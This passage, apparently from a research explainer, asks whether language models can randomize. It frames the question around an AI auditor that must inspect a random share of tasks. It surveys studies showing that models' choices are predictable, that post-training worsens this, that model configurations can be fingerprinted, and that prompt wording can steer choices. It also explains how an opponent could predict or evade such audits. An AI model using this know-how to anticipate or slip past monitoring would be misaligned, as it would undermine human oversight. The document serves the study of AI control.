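| one higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
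| one lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

People often count up or down. GPT-3.5 did so slightly less often than chance, but it almost never repeated a digit. Which habit is worse depends on what the opponent wants. Someone trying to guess the next digit would do better against people, since guessing one lower than the last digit is right about 17% of the time. Someone trying to avoid an inspector would do better against GPT-3.5. If each digit stood for a site, the site just inspected would have a 7.6% chance of being inspected again next by a person and a 0.1% chance by GPT-3.5.

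GPT-3.5 is old, but it probably isn't the only model that avoids immediate repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro also avoided them in the history that Gu and colleagues printed.

For single choices, models are much more predictable than people. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* cites psychologists' pooled data, in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7. The main model that Jang and colleagues tested chose 7 in 97% of its answers. The questions weren't identical, since at least some of the people had to name the first number that came to mind, but that seems unlikely to explain such a big difference.

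### Newer models at rock-paper-scissors

The best evidence in favour of models comes from rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B play the same programs.

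Some of the programs predicted a player's next move from patterns in earlier moves and played whatever would beat it. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT-OSS-120B won less often than they would have by choosing at random. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did slightly better than random play against the same two programs.

This doesn't show that the stronger models can randomize. The opposing programs were predictable, and a player can stay ahead of a predictable opponent by guessing its next move. Wang and colleagues also fitted simple programs to each player's choices. The program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual next move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for a random player. Some of that predictability is good play, because repeating what works is how a player beats a weak opponent. Still, an opponent who had studied the model beforehand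 would start with an advantage that the opposing programs didn't have.

### One model, many copies

An auditor's average predictability matters less if an opponent has to learn each auditor's habits separately, as is largely the case with people. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) had 20 students call out two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, and used one series to predict the other. They predicted the next digit correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance, but the rate ranged from 14% to 46% between students. Predictions based on a different student's digits were less accurate.

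An opponent can't easily look these habits up either, and has to watch the person to learn them. In their later study, Schulz and colleagues found no sign that people favoured or avoided their own birth dates, phone numbers or postcodes.

People can also become less predictable. Neuringer's students learned to randomize better with feedback, and playing against an opponent may have a similar effect. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, analysed rock-paper-scissors matches between nine people. When a player countered the move their opponent had recently favoured, the opponent's later moves tended to become more varied. This evidence is tentative because the study had few players and did not experimentally control how opponents responded. A language model can react to an opponent within a conversation, but its weights (the numbers set during training) normally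 stay fixed while people use it, so it starts a new conversation with its old habits if it has no record of the last one.

Copies of a model share those habits, so whatever an opponent learns from one copy applies to the others under the same conditions. Shared habits also make a second auditor less useful. If two copies independently pick one of ten files, each choosing file 7 with probability 97%, they will both choose it about 94% of the time. Two uniformly random picks would match only 10% of the time.

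An opponent can also collect far more data on a model than on a person. Suppose an inspector visits a site 10% of the time. After n independent observations, the standard error of an estimate of that rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

If an opponent estimates a site's 10% rate from 50 observations, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, too large to distinguish that rate from 8%. With 10,000 queries to a copy of the model, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, which is small enough to tell the two rates apart easily. If the model's weights are public, the opponent can compute the probabilities without sampling. For the numbers from 1 to 100, this took at most 200 short runs of the network per prompt.

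The opponent does need to know which model is choosing, and under what settings, but random choices can reveal this too. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for random sequences of two symbols or words. Varying the temperature, standing instructions and other settings produced 237 configurations in total. After training on about 300 sequences from each configuration, the software identified the right one 77% of the time from 32 new sequences. It almost never confused one model with another.

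The software could often distinguish configurations of the same model, so an opponent who queries a copy with the wrong instructions will learn habits that differ from the auditor's. But the differences may be small. When Richardeau and colleagues tested configurations the software hadn't seen, its closest match differed in only one setting 91% of the time. An auditor's operators could keep their instructions secret and change them often, but they would be relying on the opponent not finding a close enough copy.

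## Why does a system that samples its words fail to sample its choices?

As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a standard network doesn't branch at random while it computes its probabilities. A model can therefore check a random 10% of tasks only if the network gives "check" a probability of 10% before the software draws a token. At a temperature of 1, the logit for "skip" must exceed the logit for "check" by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the gap is 5 instead, the model checks only 0.7% of tasks, and if it is 10, about one in 22,000.

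### How large are the gaps?

If the gap between two options' logits is g, the odds are e^(g/T) to 1, so giving the likelier option a probability of p takes a temperature of

T = g / ln(p/(1 − p))

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and found that the logit for A was 14.75 higher than the logit for B. Sampling would produce the 70/30 split only at a temperature of about 17, which is 14.75 divided by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Even at a temperature of 2, the interface's maximum, the odds of A would be about 1,600 to 1. At a temperature of 1 they are about 2.5 million to 1, and GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls.

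| Target probabilities (%) | Gap between top two logits | Temperature needed for those two | Top answer's share at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 14.75 | 17 | 100% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.75 | 7 | 98% |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 9.21 | none | 100% |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | over 16 | over 55 | 100% |

In the third row, the two possible answers should be equally likely, but no temperature can make them so if the model gives one a higher probability than the other. GPT-4o followed part of this instruction, because it never gave any of the three answers with a target probability of zero.

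The gap between A and B was 6.5 when the prompt didn't mention the probabilities, and stating them made it larger. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls. The instruction therefore affects the logits, but the model responds as if asked which option was more likely. This is the step response that Yang and Zhang found in other models.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

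Temperature would be the wrong tool even if it had no upper limit. It can't change the order of the options, so if "check" has the higher of two logits, no temperature brings the audit rate below 50%. With three options, a single setting must produce two correct ratios. Temperature can produce a 50/30/20 split only if the gap between the first and second logits is already 1.26 times the gap between the second and third. The logit gap also varies so much between prompts that each prompt would need its own temperature.

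A high temperature also garbles the answer, because it raises the probability of tokens that make no sense as a reply. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes that as the temperature rises, the distribution approaches an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logit for A is 14.75 higher than for B and 25 higher than for each of 100,000 other tokens. At a temperature of 1, the other tokens almost never appear. At 2, they make up 27% of draws, while B makes up only 0.05%. At 17, where A and B have the right ratio, more than 99.9% of draws are neither A nor B.

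Even if someone blocked every token except A and B, they would still have to measure the gap between the two for each prompt. Drawing a random number would be easier.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, raised the temperature of post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B until the next token had at least as much entropy as in the base model. These versions' random numbers were still further from uniform than the base model's, and the researchers concluded that the extra entropy had pushed probability onto invalid answers.

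### When reasoning settles the choice

If a model reasons before it answers, the draw that matters may come long before the last token. In the experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), for instance, models that reason must end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X." By then, the preceding text will usually have left only one plausible letter. If r is a piece of reasoning that the model might write, the overall probability of a check is

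P(check) = Σ P(r) × P(check | r)

where the sum runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. Even if each one leads to a certain answer, the total can still be 10%, provided that reasoning with a combined probability of 10% ends in "check". So reasoning doesn't rule out a random choice, but something in the reasoning then has to be random in the right proportions.

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to imitate the sampling software by writing down a random number between 0 and 1, then picking the option whose share of the interval contained it. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's numbers averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it answered A every time. Their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.29 for numbers spread evenly over the interval. The model followed the procedure correctly, but its numbers weren't random. On two targets with five options, it often didn't follow the procedure,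 and its answer matched its number only 38% and 20% of the time.

Some choices may be settled before the reasoning begins. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the network's internal activity before the model wrote its answer, and sometimes before the first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to reverse the decision, they succeeded in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. Calling a tool isn't a random choice, so this is only indirect evidence. But if random choices work the same way, a model that appears to deliberate over which file to open may only be explaining a choice it has already made.

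Turning reasoning off doesn't solve the problem either. Gu and colleagues tried this with Gemini models, and the answers were still clearly not random. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suppressed the reasoning of OLMo 3 models on a range of ordinary tasks. The answers became less accurate on hard problems but no more varied.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

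Jang and colleagues measure error by the *total variation distance* between the target distribution P and the observed distribution Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The error is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model's answers and the target have none in common. A model that always answers A when the target is 70/30 has an error of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With five equally likely options, always giving the same answer produces an error of 0.8. Even a perfect sampler would have some error by chance, averaging about 0.03 on a fair coin and 0.06 on five equally likely options after 200 draws.

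GPT-4o was tested on five targets with eight prompts that asked for one answer per call. Some prompts told the model about its bias, some showed it examples, and some had it reason step by step. The average error ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When the model instead wrote out the probabilities and ordinary software drew from them, the error fell to 0.03, about what a perfect sampler would score.

The prompts stated the target probabilities and the model only had to repeat them, which makes this contrast less surprising. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people and the researchers pooled the answers, the error was 0.46. When it estimated the distribution in a single call, the error was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its single-call estimates were worst,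 they were more accurate than the pooled answers. So a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the sampling failure.

Asking for a list of 20 answers also gave an error of 0.03, but the lists weren't random. For each target, GPT-4o wrote ten lists with their items in nearly the same order. On the fair coin, it mostly alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the error rose to at least 0.30 on every target they tried. The model can apparently match the right proportions when the list is long enough, but an opponent who has seen one list can predict most of the next.

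### What happens during post-training

Post-training usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference tuning*, it learns to favour answers that people or other models rated above the alternatives. A final stage of *reinforcement learning* often rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

West and Potts compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. Each model generated whole numbers from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform. The post-trained versions scored roughly ten times worse or more on a standard measure of divergence, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time. Larger models did worse than smaller ones among both the base and post-trained models.

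The researchers also asked for lists of ten numbers. With 11 possible values, a random list contains about three repeats on average, and fewer than one list in 600 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, while those from every post-trained version most often had none. Some of the larger post-trained models used the numbers more evenly in these lists than their base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats, a form of quota filling.

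Jang and colleagues found that the average error also rose after post-training in three other comparisons, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. One exception was the 70/30 split, which the post-trained Llama got almost exactly right, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for its base model.

To see where the damage occurs, researchers need copies of a model from each stage of training, which OLMo's developers publish. Jang's team measured the sampling error of OLMo 2. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 thousands of requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted the requests for which a single answer made up about two-thirds or more of the replies.

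| After this stage | OLMo 2: average sampling error | OLMo 3: requests with one dominant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 17.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 35.8% |
| Preference tuning | 0.411 | 46.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 51.5% |

Both measures get worse at every stage. Further training alone doesn't cause this, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly without instructions, sampled about as well as the original base model.

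Jang's team showed the base models three examples in the prompt and the post-trained models none, which could have made the comparison unfair. To address this, they used the same prompt throughout and changed only the weights, adding a fraction of the difference between the post-trained and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose as they added more of the post-training update, from 0.20 with none of it to 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%.

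### Many distributions become one

An average error doesn't show how the distribution changes. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied those changes in OLMo 2 and in Tulu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They used 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number below 50. For each task, they started the model's answer with one of 100 openings, from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

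The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. When asked for a digit, a base model mostly chose 7 with one opening and 1 with another. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the openings led to the same distribution, which closely resembled one of the 100 distributions the base model had already produced. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto that distribution's peaks. Between the base model and the final one, the average share of answers on those peaks grew by 43% for OLMo 2 and 28% for Tulu 3. The exception was numbers from 1 to 500, where the answers didn't concentrate on the expected peaks.

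The resemblance comes partly from the method, because the researchers picked the closest match from 100 candidates after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. This selection doesn't affect the finding that the opening stopped mattering.

Fine-tuned models apparently settle on one distribution per request, and a different request can still produce a different favourite. This would explain why Samanta's team and Vo and colleagues seem to contradict each other. Samanta's team changed only the first words of the answer, while Vo and colleagues changed the request and found that wording still matters after fine-tuning. OLMo 3 answered 42 in 73% of replies when asked to choose a random number, but in only 13% when the request came up in an everyday situation, such as filling in a raffle ticket. An auditor's habits may therefore change when its operators describe the task differently, but without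 becoming any more random.

### Which part of post-training is to blame?

One suspect is the reward for correct answers. Suppose a grader gives reward a when the model checks a task and b when it skips, and the model checks with probability p. The average reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is a straight line in p, so unless a and b are equal, the reward is highest when p is 0 or 1. A grader who sees "check with probability 10%" and slightly prefers the answer "skip" is training the model to skip every time. If a and b are equal, every value of p earns the same reward, so nothing in the reward keeps the model at 10%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves more generally that putting all the probability on one correct answer is as good as any other way of dividing it among correct answers.

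Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. With this penalty, each answer's best new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). The gap between two answers' logits therefore grows by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the earlier model had the right odds of 9 to 1 against a check, the reward for skipping is 1 higher and β is 0.1, the gap grows by 10 and the odds become about 200,000 to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximizing the average reward, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure.

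This explains the step response well, but rewards for checkable answers can't be the main cause in the models above. In OLMo 2, reinforcement learning accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.21 increase in error. Mistral 7B's error more than doubled, although its public description mentions only supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues also found that versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept about 93% of the base model's variety, compared with 34% to 38% for versions that went through all the stages. That study measured how much answers differed in meaning on tasks such as summarizing and coding, so its results may not carry over exactly to random choices.

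Human preferences may explain more of it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work on *typicality bias*, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. Suppose this bias adds α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability to its reward. The formula above then raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If a model picks the number 7 in 20% of cases and spreads the rest evenly over nine other numbers, and α is three times β, the share of 7s rises to 74%. This fits the later stages in Samanta's experiments, where existing peaks grew. But raters mostly judge essays, advice and code, and it's unclear how strongly their taste for familiar prose would affect a model's choice of numbers.

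Models could also be copying people, who choose 7 too often as well. Seven was already the most common answer from West and Potts's base models. Vo and colleagues found a conversation in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data in which the user asks for a random number and the assistant suggests 42. The base model had answered 1 every time, so this example, or others like it, may have taught the fine-tuned model to answer 42. But the researchers could trace only a small fraction of favourite answers to a particular example, and they didn't retrain the model without this one to see whether it would stop answering 42.

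Imitation accounts for a model's most common choice better than for how often the model makes it. A model that imitated people accurately would choose 7 about 28% of the time, as they do, not 97%. Something else must strengthen the preference, and supervised fine-tuning can do so when the data contain only one answer to each request. If a request for a random number appears once in the data, answered with 42, the model fits that example best by always answering 42.

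Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. They fine-tuned four small models on individual people's answers to three large surveys. Before this, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. The researchers also proved that the difference between the model's and the target's probability of giving the same answer twice is at most

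√KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model fits the target distribution. As the fit improves, this difference has to shrink. Karouzos and colleagues found that the data matter too. Fine-tuning on reasoning from two other models removed 62% of OLMo 3's variety, while a version with a broader mix of sources ended up 38% below the base model.

In the most plausible account, the base model learns mild favourites from human text, fine-tuning on single answers makes one pattern dominant, and preference tuning and rewards strengthen that pattern. How much each contributes is uncertain, because each OLMo stage builds on the one before and might reduce randomness more or less on its own.

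### Base models are poor samplers too

A base model is still not a good auditor. All three base models that Jang and colleagues compared failed on both targets that had five unequal options, with errors of 0.30 to 0.37. An error of 0.10 is enough for a model that should audit 10% of the time to never audit at all. Samanta's results suggest that a base model's probabilities also depend heavily on incidental wording, so a spread that looks fairly even with one prompt may be badly skewed with another.

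Most of the evidence on training comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because few developers release the base versions of their largest models. Researchers can test the post-trained versions, but the results are mixed. Jang's team asked GPT-5.4 for a number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total, and 59 different numbers appeared, where a random source would average about 87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had a dominant answer to 78% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol to 55%, both higher than the figure for the final version of OLMo 3. Without the base versions, outsiders can't tell how much of this repetition comes from post-training.

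## Can language models stay unpredictable against an opponent?

Staying unpredictable against an opponent takes two skills. A player has to work out the right probabilities, which depend on the payoffs of the game, and then act on them. Gu and colleagues describe the second skill, for a language model, as carrying the probabilities of its strategy into the step where the software draws a token. A model that lacks only this skill could get help from a *randomizer*, an outside tool that returns a fresh random number on request. A model that also lacks the first skill may use the randomizer to choose moves with the wrong probabilities, or not use it at all.

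Finding the right probabilities for rock-paper-scissors is easy, because textbooks give them. In *The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025), 20 models each played 100 separate games, with instructions to reason about the game's equilibrium and then choose one move. All 20 correctly stated that a player should choose each move with probability one third. But Qwen2.5-Max made the same move in all 100 games, o3-mini did so in 98 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 97. An opponent who knew this would have beaten those three models nearly every time. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to equal probabilities, with a total variation distance of 0.107, while a perfect randomizer would average about 0.06.

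The wording of the prompt strongly affected which move the models chose. GPT-4o chose rock in 43% of 1,000 games when the prompt listed the moves as rock, paper, scissors, and in 92% when it listed them as scissors, rock, paper. GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beats the first move on the list. Adding an irrelevant sentence about someone skipping rocks across a lake made the models tested choose rock more often. So an opponent who can influence the text a model reads may be able to steer its move as well as predict it.

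Larger models weren't better at randomizing. Across six orderings of the moves, the average distance from equal probabilities was 0.17 for the smallest Llama model tested and 0.47 for the largest, which has about 50 times as many parameters.

### A game with one raised prize

Joshua Foster of Western University in Canada tested the two skills separately in *Do Language Models Mix?*, published in November 2026. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

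To test the choice of probabilities, Foster used the version of matching pennies in which nearly all of Goeree and Holt's volunteers went for the large prize. The prizes, in dollars, might be

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | row 80, column 10 | row 10, column 20 |
| Row chooses Bottom | row 10, column 20 | row 20, column 10 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the column player earns an average of 20 − 10p from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal when p is one half, and the row player's $80 prize doesn't appear in either expression.

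Now let q be the probability that the column player chooses Left, and let the row player's top prize be k times the base prize of $10. Measured in base prizes, the row player earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when

q = 1/k

Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8. In equilibrium, when k rises from 2 to 8, the row player still plays Top 50% of the time, but the column player plays Left 12.5% of the time instead of 50%. The test therefore shows whether a model responds to its opponent's incentives, as equilibrium requires, or to its own.

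Every model responded to its own prize. When k was 8 and the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of the people in the original experiment. A column player who always chose Right could have exploited both the models and the people.

As column players, the models varied more. They should choose Left 25% of the time when k is 4 and 12.5% when k is 8. Gemini never chose Left in either case, and Qwen3.8 did so about 2% of the time. Nemotron chose it 47% of the time in both, mostly because it took whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 chose it 16.2% of the time when k was 4 and 14.7% when k was 8. The second figure was the closest of any model's to the correct share, but this is probably a coincidence, because Gemma 4's share barely changed when it should have halved.

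The models' written reasoning shows where most of these choices went wrong. Foster read 68 randomly selected replies from the games with a raised prize. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in those from Haiku as column player, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, with only a few mistakes, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Column players who chose Right often pointed out that Right had the higher equilibrium probability, which is the reasoning behind a step response. Those who chose Left said that both actions paid them the same, and broke the tie in favour of the larger combined earnings.

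Gemini's predictions in the two roles contradicted each other. As row player, it usually predicted that the column player would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As column player, it predicted that the row player would try for the large prize, so it chose Right. When k was 8, two copies of Gemini playing each other would therefore nearly always have chosen Top and Right, the outcome where the row player earns the least. Some of its replies identified the experiment. With k at 8 and a base prize of $100, 27% of its replies as row player named Goeree or Holt, yet it chose Top 98% of the time.

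### Averages that look like mixing

When k is 2, neither action has a larger prize, and both players should choose each action half the time. All six models came close to this on average, choosing Top 49% to 50% of the time as row player. The design of the experiment produced this even split, so it doesn't show that the models were playing the equilibrium strategy.

Foster labeled the actions with neutral letters, such as J and F, and wrote 12 versions of each prompt so that each letter stood for each action, and each action came first, equally often. Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as row player. Haiku, Luna and Gemini each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Because half of the prompts listed Top first, the models chose Top about 50% of the time on average, but an opponent who could see the prompt could have predicted the choice almost every time.

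Comparing replies to the same prompt reveals the difference. If a model chooses Top with probability p, two separate replies agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 50% for a player who mixes evenly. The models' replies agreed 94% to 100% of the time. This check is cheap, and without it an experimenter who carefully varies the prompts can mistake their own variation for the model's.

### Acting on stated probabilities

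To test the second skill, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and prompted the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and started a new conversation for each decision.

When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when it should have been about 166, and Nemotron chose it in 46 of 3,840, when it should have been about 666. This is the step response that Yang and Zhang found in earlier models. Reasoning before answering doubled Qwen3.8's average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

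Gemma 4 often seemed to act out a random draw in its reasoning. A keyword search suggested that about two-thirds of its replies described an imagined outcome, such as the result of a die roll. Yet in 3,840 replies where the letters had unequal probabilities, it never chose the less likely one.

A player in a real contest usually remembers its earlier moves, so Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with a list of its previous choices. When the target was 50%, this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. They did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. An opponent who bet on a switch every time would have won at least four bets in five against them. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

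With a target of one in three, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 sequences, so the two models were filling a quota. An opponent could also predict their first choice, because they almost never began a sequence with the less likely letter. Haiku, Luna and Gemini mostly ignored the list of their earlier choices when the probabilities were unequal. They chose the less likely letter 5, 25 and 17 times in 960 decisions, and usually kept avoiding it even when the list showed that they had never chosen it as they were supposed to.

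Models can also be predictable when they play each other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, with a prompt that stated the equilibrium mix. When models with 32 to 72 billion parameters answered without reasoning, they split their choices almost exactly 50/50 between heads and tails because they kept alternating. In some games at temperature zero, the frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly, but one player won every round because the other never adapted, even though it could see the results.

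The researchers also generated 12 games that have only a mixed equilibrium and gave the actions the neutral labels Circle and Square. None of the four models came close to equilibrium play in any game. At temperature zero, two copies of the smallest model settled into a fixed pair of actions in five of the games, and one copy then lost every remaining round.

### Opponents who know the habits

West and Potts measured how much a model loses to an opponent that knows its exact probabilities. They used the Llama 3.1 base models and the post-trained versions described earlier. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with a record of the rounds so far. Before every round, a program read the probabilities the model gave to each possible move and played whatever beats the most likely one. The program could not see which move was actually drawn, so a model that chose each move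 with equal probability would have broken even on average.

The researchers also had the models play hide-and-seek. The model picks one of seven hiding places, and the program searches the most likely one. A model that picks each place with equal probability stays hidden 86% of the time.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses per 100 rounds | Hide-and-seek: stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
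| Even choice | 0 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −21.6 | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's post-training | −36.9 | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's post-training | −50.1 | 31.0% |

The base models did best at both sizes and in both games, but they still lost far more than an even player would. The larger base model did better than the smaller one, whereas Meta's larger post-trained model did worse than its smaller one.

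The program always searches the most likely place, so its success rate depends directly on min-entropy, the measure based on an attacker's best guess. It found the larger post-trained model 69% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.5 bits of min-entropy. The base model had about 2 bits, and seven equally likely places would give 2.8.

In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The 70B version's next move was sometimes almost certain.

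Few opponents can read a model's probabilities before each move, but habits like these can put a model at a disadvantage even against an opponent that isn't looking for them. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots in matches of 50 rounds. The first bot usually repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its own last move. The second usually repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its own last move beats. Neither bot kept a record of its opponent's moves.

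On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost against the first bot and 6.4 fewer than they lost against the second. In an earlier experiment, people playing the same bots won more rounds than they lost against both.

After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move that their last one beats, which can explain both of their results. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and switches to scissors. The first bot repeats paper after its win, so the model wins the next round. The second bot switches from paper to rock, so the model loses again. The model then switches to paper and the bot switches to scissors, and the model keeps losing until one of them breaks the pattern.

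People changed their habits when they faced the second bot, but the models hardly changed theirs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested were better at beating predictable programs, though that didn't show that they could randomize.

### With a randomizer on offer

Foster repeated both tests with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt said the tool was available "if you find it useful" and allowed up to four draws per decision. The model decided whether to draw a number and how to use it.

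This almost entirely fixed the task with stated probabilities. The models asked for a number in more than 99% of decisions and nearly always used it correctly, for instance by choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. A perfect randomizer would have had an error of about 2.5 points with the same number of replies, so Haiku's remaining error is no more than chance would produce. The other five models also came close to a perfect randomizer's error.

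The game was harder, because the prompt didn't supply the probabilities or say that the choice should be random. To see what an opponent could gain, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best fixed action, and the other half to measure what that action earned. The opponent therefore learned from only 5 replies per prompt for Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and 20 for the other models. The gains in the table are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all the prizes.

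| Model | Used the tool as row player, k = 8 | Chose Top, without → with tool, k = 8 | Opponent's gain, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% → 55% | 26% → none |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% → 58% | 24% → 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 97% → 53% | 56% → 14% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99% → 74% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% → 78% | 16% → 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99.7% → 99% | 24% → 11% |

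An informed opponent still gained about 4% to 14% against four of the six models. The gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to distinguish from zero, but with so few replies, that isn't strong evidence of safety. The gain against Luna could be as high as about 9% within the margin of error, and Luna still chose Top more often than it should have.

Gemma 4 clearly could use the random-number tool, since it did so in every decision with stated probabilities. It also used the tool in 98% of games when k was 2, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Gemini used it in every game when k was 2 and in 38% when k was 8. Both models randomized when the two actions looked equally good and mostly stopped when one prize stood out, although the equilibrium called for a random choice in every version of the game.

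Nemotron's choices became more random, but with the wrong probabilities. It used the tool in 94% of games with a raised prize, but as column player it still chose Left 31% of the time when k was 8, instead of 12.5%. This can be costly when the opponent wins $80 for matching on Left.

### Is a one-off game a fair test?

One could object that the game doesn't test whether models can randomize, because the prompt never asks them to. It describes a one-time decision, and no money changes hands. If the other player uses the equilibrium mix, both actions earn the same on average, so a player who picks one loses nothing. Picking one is a mistake only if the opponent can predict it. Most people in the original experiment also picked one action, and a single choice doesn't show that they were unable to randomize.

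This is a good reason not to treat the 95% to 99.7% as a measure of ability. The results with the tool also support the objection. Haiku and Luna chose Top nearly every time without the tool and a little over half the time with it, even though the prompt still didn't ask for a random choice. Apparently they could find roughly the right mix but needed either a way to carry it out or a hint that randomness was relevant. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the tool came with an added paragraph about random numbers.

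But the objection doesn't apply to the task with stated probabilities, where the models failed despite an explicit request. Guo and colleagues also gave models six meaningless strings of letters and told them to choose each with probability one sixth. The models still favoured the strings in the middle of the list.

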